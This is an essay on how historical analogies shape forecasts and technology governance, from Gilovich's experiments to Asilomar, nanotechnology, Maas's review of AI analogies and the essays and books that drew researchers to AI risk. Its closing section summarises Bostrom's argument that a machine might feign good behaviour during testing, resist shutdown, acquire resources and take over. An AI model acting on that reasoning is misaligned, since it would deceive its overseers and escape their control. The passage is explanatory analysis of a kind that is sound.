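Unlike historians, experimenters can change which past event people are reminded of while keeping the present problem the same. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science undergraduates a hypothetical international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response, even though how refugees travel has no bearing on whether an intervention would work.

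Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position. The samples were small, and misjudging an invented player had no consequences for the coaches. But coaches judge players for a living, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

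People are also bad at noticing a useful case when it looks different from the problem they face. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in 1980 with a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, because a large force on any one road would set off mines.

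About one person in ten solves the puzzle without having read the story. In these experiments, about three in ten solved it after reading the story, and about three quarters solved it once the experimenter hinted that the story might help. Most participants could use the analogy, but many did not think of it without the hint, presumably because a tumour does not look like a fortress.

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, summarise the general pattern. Surface similarities largely determine which past case people recall. Once they have a case in mind, they pay more attention to structural similarities and can often disregard differences that do not affect the outcome. The division is not absolute, but it helps to explain what May saw in the archives. Officials tend to think first of a case that looks like the present problem, and may then reason from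 it quite carefully without noticing that a less obvious case would have been a better guide.

Spellman and Holyoak ran their own study in the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of the war had compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents had warned of another Vietnam. (Jeffrey Record's essay on American over-reliance on such reasoning also concentrates on Munich and Vietnam.) The researchers asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Hussein was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United States and President George Bush.

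They analysed the answers of the 42 students who had matched Iraq with Germany, named a counterpart for Kuwait, and matched the United States with either America or Britain and Bush with either country's wartime leader. Twenty-one matched the United States with the wartime United States and Bush with Franklin Roosevelt, while 13 matched the United States with Britain and Bush with Churchill. The other eight matched the United States with one country and Bush with the other country's leader. Twenty-three of the 42 also named a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, and their answers depended on which country they had matched with the United States. Those who had already used Britain for the United States usually chose France for Saudi Arabia.

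So people who know the source match it to the target coherently. But coherence did not settle what the analogy meant, because Bush could be matched with Churchill, who fought Hitler from the beginning, or with Roosevelt, whose country entered the war more than two years later. It also did not help anyone judge whether Iraq was as dangerous as Germany had been, which was the point in dispute. A third of the 122 students could not name a counterpart for Bush or for the United States, even though the comparison with Hitler had been widely reported.

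### How far a lesson changes a forecast

Ghilani and colleagues tested whether a lesson from the past changes what people expect. In March 2015 they had 132 psychology students, most of them Belgian, read either that the harsh treatment of Germany in the Treaty of Versailles had led to the Second World War or that appeasement in the Munich agreement had. The students then took part in what they believed was a separate study, in which they read an invented newspaper article about the nuclear talks with Iran. The article described American policy as either conciliatory or uncompromising. The students then divided 100 percentage points among three things Iran might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, pursue weapons, or give up its programme.

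If people apply such lessons, they should see a conciliatory policy as more dangerous after reading about Munich than after reading about Versailles. On average, the researchers found no reliable sign of this in 2015, or in August 2016 when they repeated the study with 392 people in Britain. The expected pattern did appear in 2015 among students who reported knowing little about the news and about Iran. The researchers noticed this only after their main test had failed, but they predicted it in advance for the British study, where the effect of the lesson again depended on knowledge. Better-informed participants who had read about Munich tended, if anything, to go against the lesson.

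Two further studies used different events. In the first, 361 participants read about the American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some were told that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the rest that they had prevented something worse. Those who thought the strikes had backfired rated the likely success of Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State group about four points lower on a scale from −100 to 100. This result needs some caution, because the unadjusted averages in the article's table show the opposite difference.

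The last study, with 397 participants, found no effect. It concerned the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, and participants read that Kosovo's 1991 referendum had been either a major or a minor cause of the war there. Because both versions described Kosovo's referendum as a cause, the researchers could not tell whether the comparison had influenced both groups equally or neither group.

The average effect across all four studies was d = −0.08. Here d is a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and the minus sign means that predictions moved in the direction of the lesson. This effect is tiny and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered three of the studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. Among people whose knowledge of the present case was one standard deviation below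 average, the effect was −0.24, which is still small and is less certain in a calculation that allows the true effect to differ between studies.

In the air-strike study, participants who thought the two situations were alike were no more affected than those who did not. Ghilani and colleagues point out that Gilovich's students also responded to reminders without seeing any particular resemblance. A comparison may therefore influence people even if they reject it when asked.

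### Persuading the public

Blair and colleagues found larger effects when they asked people to judge a decision rather than predict an outcome after reading about the past. In their three preregistered surveys, which covered 4,444 American adults, a fictional president used an analogy to explain a decision, and respondents judged whether the president had chosen the best strategy.

Each survey described a crisis in 2030. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president orders a strong military response. Everyone read the same scenario, but some also read that the president had cited the 1938 Munich agreement. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban missile crisis, and the mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar with the war in Bosnia. Reading an analogy added an average of 7.4 percentage points to the share of people who thought the president had chosen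 the best strategy.

That gain is relative to a president who gives no reason. In the third survey, the researchers also had the president cite either a gut feeling or the advice of experts from the State and Defense Departments. The analogy persuaded more people than the gut feeling did, but the researchers detected no difference between the analogy and the expert advice. Historical analogy seems to persuade people much as other respectable reasons do.

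Comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippine–American War did not have a statistically significant effect. The president used them to argue against overthrowing the government of Iran, but the policy under discussion was a limited strike on Iranian nuclear sites, and an argument against one option apparently does little to support a different one.

The analogies improved the president's own image most. Favourable views of the president's personal qualities, such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history, rose by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the belief that the policy would succeed. A leader who mentions a past event can evidently look well informed to people who know little about it.

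These studies did not test whether analogies produce good predictions, and an analogy can win support for a policy whether or not the policy is wise. Blair and colleagues used invented crises, so there were no real outcomes to compare with people's opinions. Ghilani and colleagues measured how much forecasts changed, but not whether they were accurate.

### Making analogies more accurate

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped design a school course on decision-making in Israel. When he asked his team how long they would need to prepare their proposal for the education ministry, they estimated between 18 and 30 months. He then asked a colleague with experience of such projects to think of similar ones. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight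 years.

The colleague had known all this when he made his first estimate but had not used it. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) developed a method that requires experts to use such knowledge. They suspected that people who forecast by analogy usually look for one case that supports their view and stop there.

For example, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after deciding that Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable port, and they looked no further. Critics objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

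May had already proposed a remedy with the political scientist Richard Neustadt in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they are merely presuming. Officials should then list separately how each suggested analogy resembles the present and how it differs.

The *Mayaguez* affair shows how this could help. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, compared this with North Korea's capture of the *Pueblo* in 1968. They thought both governments had meant to humiliate the United States, and they wanted to avoid long negotiations like President Johnson's. They sent a rescue mission, in which more Americans died than had been taken hostage.

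The obvious likeness was that a small communist state had captured an American ship and its crew. But the *Pueblo* was a navy intelligence ship, while the *Mayaguez* carried commercial cargo. The Khmer Rouge had also taken the Cambodian capital less than a month before, and it was unclear whether their leaders had ordered the seizure. These differences cast doubt on the supposed intention to humiliate, which was the main reason to expect another *Pueblo*, though they do not prove that a rescue was wrong.

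Neustadt and May offered a sensible discipline but no measurements of how well it works. A determined official can also fill either list with trivial items. Green and Armstrong's method goes further by requiring several cases, giving each a score and taking the final forecast out of the expert's hands. Green and Armstrong (2004), in a working paper also called *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, set out five steps:

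1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target situation, if possible with a list of outcomes that might follow.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogy and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes best matches what happened in that earlier case.
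5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

In one test, a telephone company had made a hostile bid for another. An expert thought of a bank takeover, a merger of government agencies and a merger of two facilities, and rated their similarity to this case at 8, 4 and 3. The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the original price, so the administrator recorded that outcome as the forecast.

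Green and Armstrong used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a strike threat by professional sports players and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the ones that had already happened and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. The percentages below are averages over the eight conflicts.

| Method | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
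|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% | – |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% | 53 |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more cases, and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Experts who relied on their own judgement did barely better than chance. Those who recalled a single case did only slightly better, which fits May's complaint about officials who stop at the first comparison. Most of the improvement came from experts who could recall at least two cases.

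The fixed rule also helped. In 22 instances, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Neither experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy.

The advantage varied by case. For the dam, structured analogies were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unaided judgement. For the nurses' dispute, unaided judgement was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for structured analogies. In the telephone takeover, all eight unaided forecasts and eleven of the twelve from structured analogies were wrong.

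Eight conflicts are too few to establish how large the improvement is. Green and Armstrong also did not always assign experts to the two methods at random, and the structured questionnaire took more effort, so the people who returned it may have been more diligent. Those who could recall several cases may have been better forecasters anyway. However, the researchers counted experts who tried the structured method but could think of no analogies as unaided. These experts did slightly better than the others in that group, so including them raised the score the structured method was compared against. The evidence favours listing several cases over trusting one, but it does not justify much confidence in a figure such as 60 per cent.

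### From students, voters and wars to AI developers

None of these researchers studied people who build AI. The findings about memory are probably the most applicable to them, because they come from tasks as different as treating a tumour and rating a football player. AI developers, like anyone else, will tend to recall events that look like AI development, such as those involving a secret laboratory, a race between great powers or a new machine, but a more useful case may come from a field they have never thought to compare with AI.

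It is less certain that the small effects on forecasts carry over to AI researchers and executives. An AI researcher who understands how a model learns may have no special knowledge of whether China would keep to a treaty, so a historical lesson could sway that researcher more about the treaty than about the model. Ghilani and colleagues also suggest that very knowledgeable people might rely heavily on analogies, as policymakers appear to, although they found no sign of this in their data.

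Johnson's advisers remembered the events they cited. Rusk, for example, was in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began. Today's AI developers, by contrast, know the Manhattan Project from books and films. Forecasts in Green and Armstrong's tests were right 49 per cent of the time when they rested on a case that the expert or someone close to them had lived through, and 37 per cent when the expert knew the case only from other people's accounts. The difference is not conclusive, but it gives some reason to trust second-hand analogies less.

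Blair and colleagues' results apply most naturally to executives who address legislators or the public. An executive who compares AI with the atomic bomb may come across as thoughtful and well informed whether or not the comparison is sound. Legislators might be harder to impress than survey respondents. Blair and colleagues did not test political elites, but they expect similar results because the findings of earlier experiments on the public have usually held for elites too.

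Structured analogies can only help where similar cases have already ended, so they cannot be used to estimate the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They are better suited to predicting how people will behave, such as whether rival companies would keep an agreement to slow down or whether governments would accept inspections. These questions resemble the disputes that Green and Armstrong used, and history contains many similar cases. The method is also quick. Experts who worked alone typically spent about half an hour on a conflict, so an AI company could consult five of them in less than a day.

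## Analogies in the governance of genes and nanotechnology, 1975 to 2018

Rival researchers have agreed to stop risky work at least once. In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Everyone complied, though no law required it. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed on conditions for resuming the work.

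Asilomar has since become the standard example of scientists controlling their own technology. Supporters of nanotechnology, which by the early 2000s mostly meant engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, thought instead of genetically modified (GM) food. They had watched European shoppers refuse it and feared that the same would happen to their own field.

### From a telephone call to a rulebook

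In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer workshop, where one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, realised that the new DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", but his objection on the telephone rested on a biological mechanism, a tumour virus in a gut bacterium. Berg consulted colleagues, could not be certain that his staff were safe, and postponed the experiment.

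By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to combine DNA, which allowed many more laboratories to make organisms with combined DNA. In 1974 Berg organised a letter asking scientists not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses, until a conference could assess the danger.

That conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 16 journalists and a few lawyers attended alongside the scientists. At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone.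 His talk frightened the audience, and they endorsed a set of recommendations the next day.

The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on one, and the recommendations passed overwhelmingly. Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, were among the few who opposed them. Cohen later complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

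The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. These matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit (P4). Biological containment had three levels. The second required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and the third also required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

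A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH money. Companies were free to ignore them but complied. As experiments continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by 1995 it no longer regulated most recombinant DNA experiments, some of which had become high-school exercises.

Fiction may have added to the pressure on the scientists. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that visions of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a lethal organism from space (filmed in 1971), increased public fear. Many other accounts repeat this claim, but nobody seems to have measured the effect, and the scientists' own alarm is easy to explain without it.

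### Whether Asilomar worked

Berg considers the conference a success. Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and he knows of no documented harm to public health. He also thinks researchers won the public's trust by pointing out the danger themselves and letting reporters watch them argue.

The safety record is good evidence that the technology was safe but poor evidence that the precautions worked, because they had almost nothing to contain. Grace (2015) makes this distinction in *The Asilomar Conference*. She thinks the rules would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She also gives an example of how little a partial precaution can help. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. They halve the harm if the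 organism causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month.

The claim about trust is also doubtful. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalled half a decade of recriminations after Asilomar, with bills in Congress, town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban. Congress never passed a law. Many of the scientists regarded that as a victory, because avoiding outside regulation had been one of their aims.

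Some critics object to that aim. In *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that the scientists at Asilomar had narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escape from a laboratory, and so made themselves the people best qualified to answer it. The essay quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

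Jasanoff and her co-authors connect the conference's narrow agenda to the later fight over GM crops. The conference did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, or what they might do to farmers and food supplies. When companies began to sell GM crops, disputes over these questions led to boycotts, import restrictions and the destruction of test plots. Berg replies that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the dangerous experiments already planned, because such uses were still far off in 1975.

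Berg's reply fairly defends the agenda for those three days, but it does not explain why so few people from outside molecular biology had a say in the years that followed. The critics' causal claim also has a weakness. The conference left out the social consequences of genetically engineered medicines too, yet countries that reject GM food have accepted drugs made by the same methods. Something besides the 1975 agenda must explain the difference. Perhaps patients could see how a new drug helped them, while shoppers saw no benefit to themselves in a modified soya bean.

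### Repeating Asilomar for gene editing

Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes. He thought the scientists of 1975 had been able to compromise because they all wanted the research to continue, whereas people who disagree about the moral status of an embryo have little reason to compromise. He also noted that money was now at stake. Yet in March 2015 he, Baltimore and other scientists called for a halt to making heritable changes to the human genome. CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method of editing genes, had made such changes feasible.

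The American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington that December. They invited ethicists, lawyers and social scientists as well as biologists, and discussed the ethical questions that Asilomar had excluded, so they had learned from its critics. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society, but they did not ask scientists to stop laboratory research.

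In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but the summit had no means of stopping him beforehand. The 1974 pause also had no formal enforcement, but it covered a small field in which the leading scientists knew each other and most depended on the same funder. It lasted only until a meeting seven months away. A pause is harder to maintain when it has no end date and the field has thousands of laboratories.

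### Repeating Asilomar for AI

MIRI commissioned Grace's study because people had begun to cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can foresee a danger and act in time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says the aim was to check whether that basic story was true and what it might teach about AI. This is a more careful use of history than most in the preceding sections. Grace interviewed Berg and Baltimore, and she listed in advance the features that made work on AI risk look unpromising, so that she could see whether Asilomar had shared them:

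- The danger is unlike earlier ones.
- Few eminent scientists are worried.
- The prediction rests on complicated reasoning.
- The precautions are of little use if the danger is not real.
- There is little chance to learn from mistakes.
- People are acting fifteen years or more ahead.

Asilomar resembled the AI case in the complexity of the reasoning and the lack of feedback, and to some extent in the novelty of the danger and the narrowness of the precautions. It differed in that several of the most distinguished molecular biologists led the effort, and the experiments that worried them were ready to begin. Asilomar is therefore not evidence that scientists will prepare for a danger that is decades away.

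Both differences have shrunk since Grace wrote. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people in the field now expect dangerous systems within years. But Grace also recorded conditions that had made agreement easier in 1975, including a small field and little commercial involvement. AI has become larger and more commercial, and so less like the field that met at Asilomar. Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for researchers to govern themselves in this way.

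Grace also found that scientists at the time tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous, another obstacle that probably applies to any such field. Pollack, whose call had started the episode, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and executives to Asilomar for a conference on beneficial AI. It had held an earlier one in Puerto Rico in 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that its co-founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, was among the speakers at Asilomar (CSER, 2017). Grace's study cites Rees as suspecting that a voluntary consensus like that of 1975 would be harder to reach now, because competition and commercial pressure had grown.

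The organisers of the 2017 conference copied the 1975 meeting's location, its invitation-only format and the idea that experts should leave with an agreed text. The result was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 points on research, ethics and longer-term issues. But Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* describes an "Asilomar" as essentially a call by scientists to halt their research until a meeting can sort out the issues. The 2017 conference does not fit that definition, because researchers had not stopped work beforehand and did not need the principles to resume it.

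The principles were also much vaguer than the rules of 1976. One is that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". People could reasonably disagree about whether a company meets that standard, whereas an inspector can check whether a laboratory has an airlock. No funder made following the principles a condition of funding.

Six years later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that cited the principles and asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter has collected more than 30,000 signatures, but the leading companies did not pause.

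Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the 2017 conference repeated the main fault of 1975 by letting the people who build a technology define its problems. They consider 2017 worse because many participants had a financial interest in AI, and because the discussion of distant catastrophes drew attention away from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The complaint about financial interest is strong, and Berg had made it about industry in general. The complaint about distant catastrophes is harder to reconcile with critics' objection that the original Asilomar considered only immediate danger. A wider group might have asked about the future of farming in 1975 and about people already treated unfairly by software in 2017.

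### Nanotechnology and the fear of another GM food

The US government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology in 2000, a few years after GM crops had met resistance in Europe. In April 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told a committee of the House of Representatives that GM food had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that nanotechnology could do the same. She thought a lack of public scientific data about risk had hurt the GM industry. She offered the Human Genome Project as a better example because it had set aside part of its budget to study ethical and social questions.

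Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that year. It provided for research on the social and environmental effects of nanotechnology and for public discussion, such as through citizens' panels. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society, one in Arizona and one in Santa Barbara.

The British government held a national debate on GM crops in 2003, after many people had made up their minds. The next year, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology and recommended that public discussion start early this time. They also recommended that regulators treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, because very small particles can behave differently from larger ones.

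The GM comparison probably influenced these decisions. Scientists and officials used it before they committed money to early research on social effects and early conversations with the public, and the comparison supported both. But the Human Genome Project was a precedent for much of this spending and involved no food scare, so it is impossible to say how much of the spending depended on fear of a backlash.

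The public did not reject nanotechnology as had been feared. *Anticipating the Perceived Risk of Nanotechnologies* (Satterfield et al., 2009) combined 22 surveys and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one. About 44 per cent were unsure. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but this apparent accident had little lasting effect, and the spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles. Nanotechnology did meet some organised opposition. The ETC Group, which had also campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium, and protesters disrupted a series of public debates that the French government sponsored in 2009 and 2010.

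The panels and centres probably did not prevent a backlash, since they involved very few people and surveys show that much of the public had barely heard of nanotechnology. More likely, the comparison was a poor guide to public opinion from the start. Nanotechnology reached most people as an ingredient in sunscreen, coatings and electronics, and few had any reason to see it as a single thing they could refuse. The philosopher Ronald Sandler and the political scientist W. D. Kay had argued in *The GMO-Nanotech (Dis)Analogy?* (2006) that the comparison overstated the likelihood of a backlash and gave people the wrong idea of why the public should be consulted, by making consultation look like a way to secure acceptance.

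A second comparison, with asbestos, was more useful because researchers could test it. Some carbon nanotubes, like the most dangerous asbestos fibres, are long, thin and durable, and the body's scavenger cells cannot swallow them whole. In 2008 the toxicologist Craig Poland and his colleagues injected different nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The experiment did not establish how much workers inhale, or that nanotubes cause cancer in people. But it supported a specific warning about long nanotubes rather than a general unease about small particles.

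Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg (2018), a researcher in science and technology studies, examined both comparisons in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*. She argues that analogies help people explore what a new technology might do, a use she calls "analogical imagination", but also restrict what people imagine, because each one frames the technology in a particular way. She says people also build analogies to persuade others that an assessment, a funding policy or a form of regulation is justified. She asks people who use analogies to pay attention to these effects, but does not want to abolish analogies.

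The dispute over GM food fits her account well. Colvin concluded from it that scientists should produce and publish more data, while the ETC Group concluded that governments should halt nanotechnology until they had rules for it. Both could describe what had happened to GM food accurately and still disagree, because they chose different causes for the same outcome, much as Truman's generation could blame the Second World War on Munich or on Versailles.

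### Maas's five stages

The Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, cites the GM and asbestos comparisons as evidence that analogies can influence how a society first debates a technology. This belongs to the fourth of five stages at which he thinks they affect policy:

1. Inventors and investors decide what to build.
2. Academics decide which effects to study, and in which discipline.
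3. Governments and campaigners decide which problems deserve attention.
4. Policymakers decide what kind of problem it is and which remedies to consider.
5. Legislators write laws, and courts apply them.

Maas documents the influence of analogies best for older technologies. At the first stage, he cites research suggesting that engineers kept believing in electric cars in the early 2000s partly because they saw them as computers on wheels. At the third stage, campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by describing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against autonomous weapons. For over a decade the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea, and Maas connects this to the military's larger role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American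 courts that heard censorship cases about search engines compared search results with newspaper editorials.

The court rulings are the strongest of these examples because judges have to publish their reasons, but a judge may decide on a result first and look for the analogy afterwards. The military example is weaker because foreign hackers would have given the Pentagon a reason to expand its computer defences whatever it called the internet, although the term may have affected which organisation got the job.

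Maas relies more on inference for AI, reasoning that because metaphors mattered for the internet, "we should expect them" to matter for AI too. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas suggests that a chatbot's maker might get some of this protection if courts treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for false statements if they treat it as the author of its answers. The Supreme Court could have clarified the law in two 2023 cases about recommendation algorithms, but avoided the question. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the programs to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. Maas describes this dispute accurately, but no court had decided it when he wrote.

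Maas's notes on what each of the 55 analogies would emphasise to policymakers are sensible, but he did not measure how often officials use the analogies or check whether those who do then choose different policies. His list therefore cannot show whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons has had more effect than comparing it to electricity.

Maas recommends that policymakers ask which features of AI a comparison brings out, which it hides, and what other comparisons they could have used. He does not try to pick the best analogy. His advice resembles Green and Armstrong's, which is to list several cases before making a forecast. They compared the resulting forecasts with what had happened, but nobody has yet made a similar comparison for laws.

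## The books that brought researchers to AI risk, 2008 to 2026

Many of the people who took up AI risk in the late 2000s and 2010s learned the argument from a small number of essays and books, most often by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The machines that worried them did not exist, whereas the biologists who paused their work in 1974 were worried about experiments that colleagues were ready to start.

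### Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote several hundred blog posts that readers call the Sequences. Most are about how to reason, for example how to notice when you are defending a belief instead of testing it. According to *my suggestions on beginner steps in ai alignment*, a guide for newcomers, he wrote them to prepare people for research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

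Some of the essays deal with that problem directly. In Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a machine that brings about any outcome you specify. You ask for her to be far from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Norbert Wiener had used "The Monkey's Paw" in much the same way in 1964. Yudkowsky argued that adding a few conditions would not make the wish safe, because people care about more things than a short list can cover.

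*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015, uses its plot to teach habits of reasoning. In this version, Harry was raised by an Oxford professor and wants to test spells by experiment. On the train to the school of magic, he tells Hermione Granger that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asks her to find it by proposing other triples. She tries several that go up by two, learns that they all fit, and announces that this is the rule. The numbers only have to increase, but she never tried a triple that her theory ruled out. The psychologist Peter Wason ran this experiment in 1960, and most of his participants also announced a wrong rule at first.

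The novel contains hardly any AI, so its effect on views of AI depends on what readers read next. Sonia Joseph, who later went into AI research, first read it at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She felt out of place at her Massachusetts high school, and she told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders" (*Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*). She looked for more of the author's work and found his writing on AI.

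Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who recommended the novel in a talk at Grinnell College, describes a similar path. He did not read regularly at the time, and he says he kept reading partly because of a slightly addictive personality. He thinks the novel may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which seem opaque at first, because it makes readers wonder what it would be like to think as clearly as Harry. When his younger brother was about to enter college, Turner had a set of the novel printed for him.

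The novel may also make readers trust Yudkowsky more, but that is a weaker reason to believe him about AI. A reader can look up Wason's experiment and confirm that people make Hermione's mistake. But Harry defeats his enemies by careful reasoning because Yudkowsky wrote the story that way, so his victories don't give readers evidence that people who reason like him are usually right about hard questions.

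Many people in one community seem to have come this way. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and has close ties to Yudkowsky's readers, some participants looked for questions that would split the group in half. One of them later recalled that the first question to do so was whether people were there because of the novel. This is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, and attending the reunion is not the same as working on AI risk. Max Harms also names Neel Nanda and Mihály Bárász among the researchers the novel helped bring in, though he doubts that it clearly did more than the essays.

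### *Superintelligence* and *Crystal Society*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a work of philosophy, opens with a fable that he leaves unfinished. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a servant. One of them asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg anyway.

The argument that follows does not need the sparrows. Its main steps are roughly these:

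1. A system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not want anything that people would recognise as good.
2. Many different goals give a machine the same intermediate reasons for action. It can usually achieve more if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal and acquires resources. This is called instrumental convergence.
3. If one machine gets far ahead of everyone else, it may be able to act on those reasons before anyone can stop it.
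4. Good behaviour during testing would not rule this out, since a machine that expects to be stronger later has a reason to cooperate while it is weak.

A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. The first is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open which goals engineers will produce. The third depends on how fast the leading system improves compared with its rivals, so someone who expects many similar systems to advance together could agree with Bostrom about goals and still think a takeover unlikely. Because the book separates these steps, it is a better guide to disagreement than an image such as the paperclip maximiser, which combines them. It also reached people outside academic philosophy, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both recommended it.

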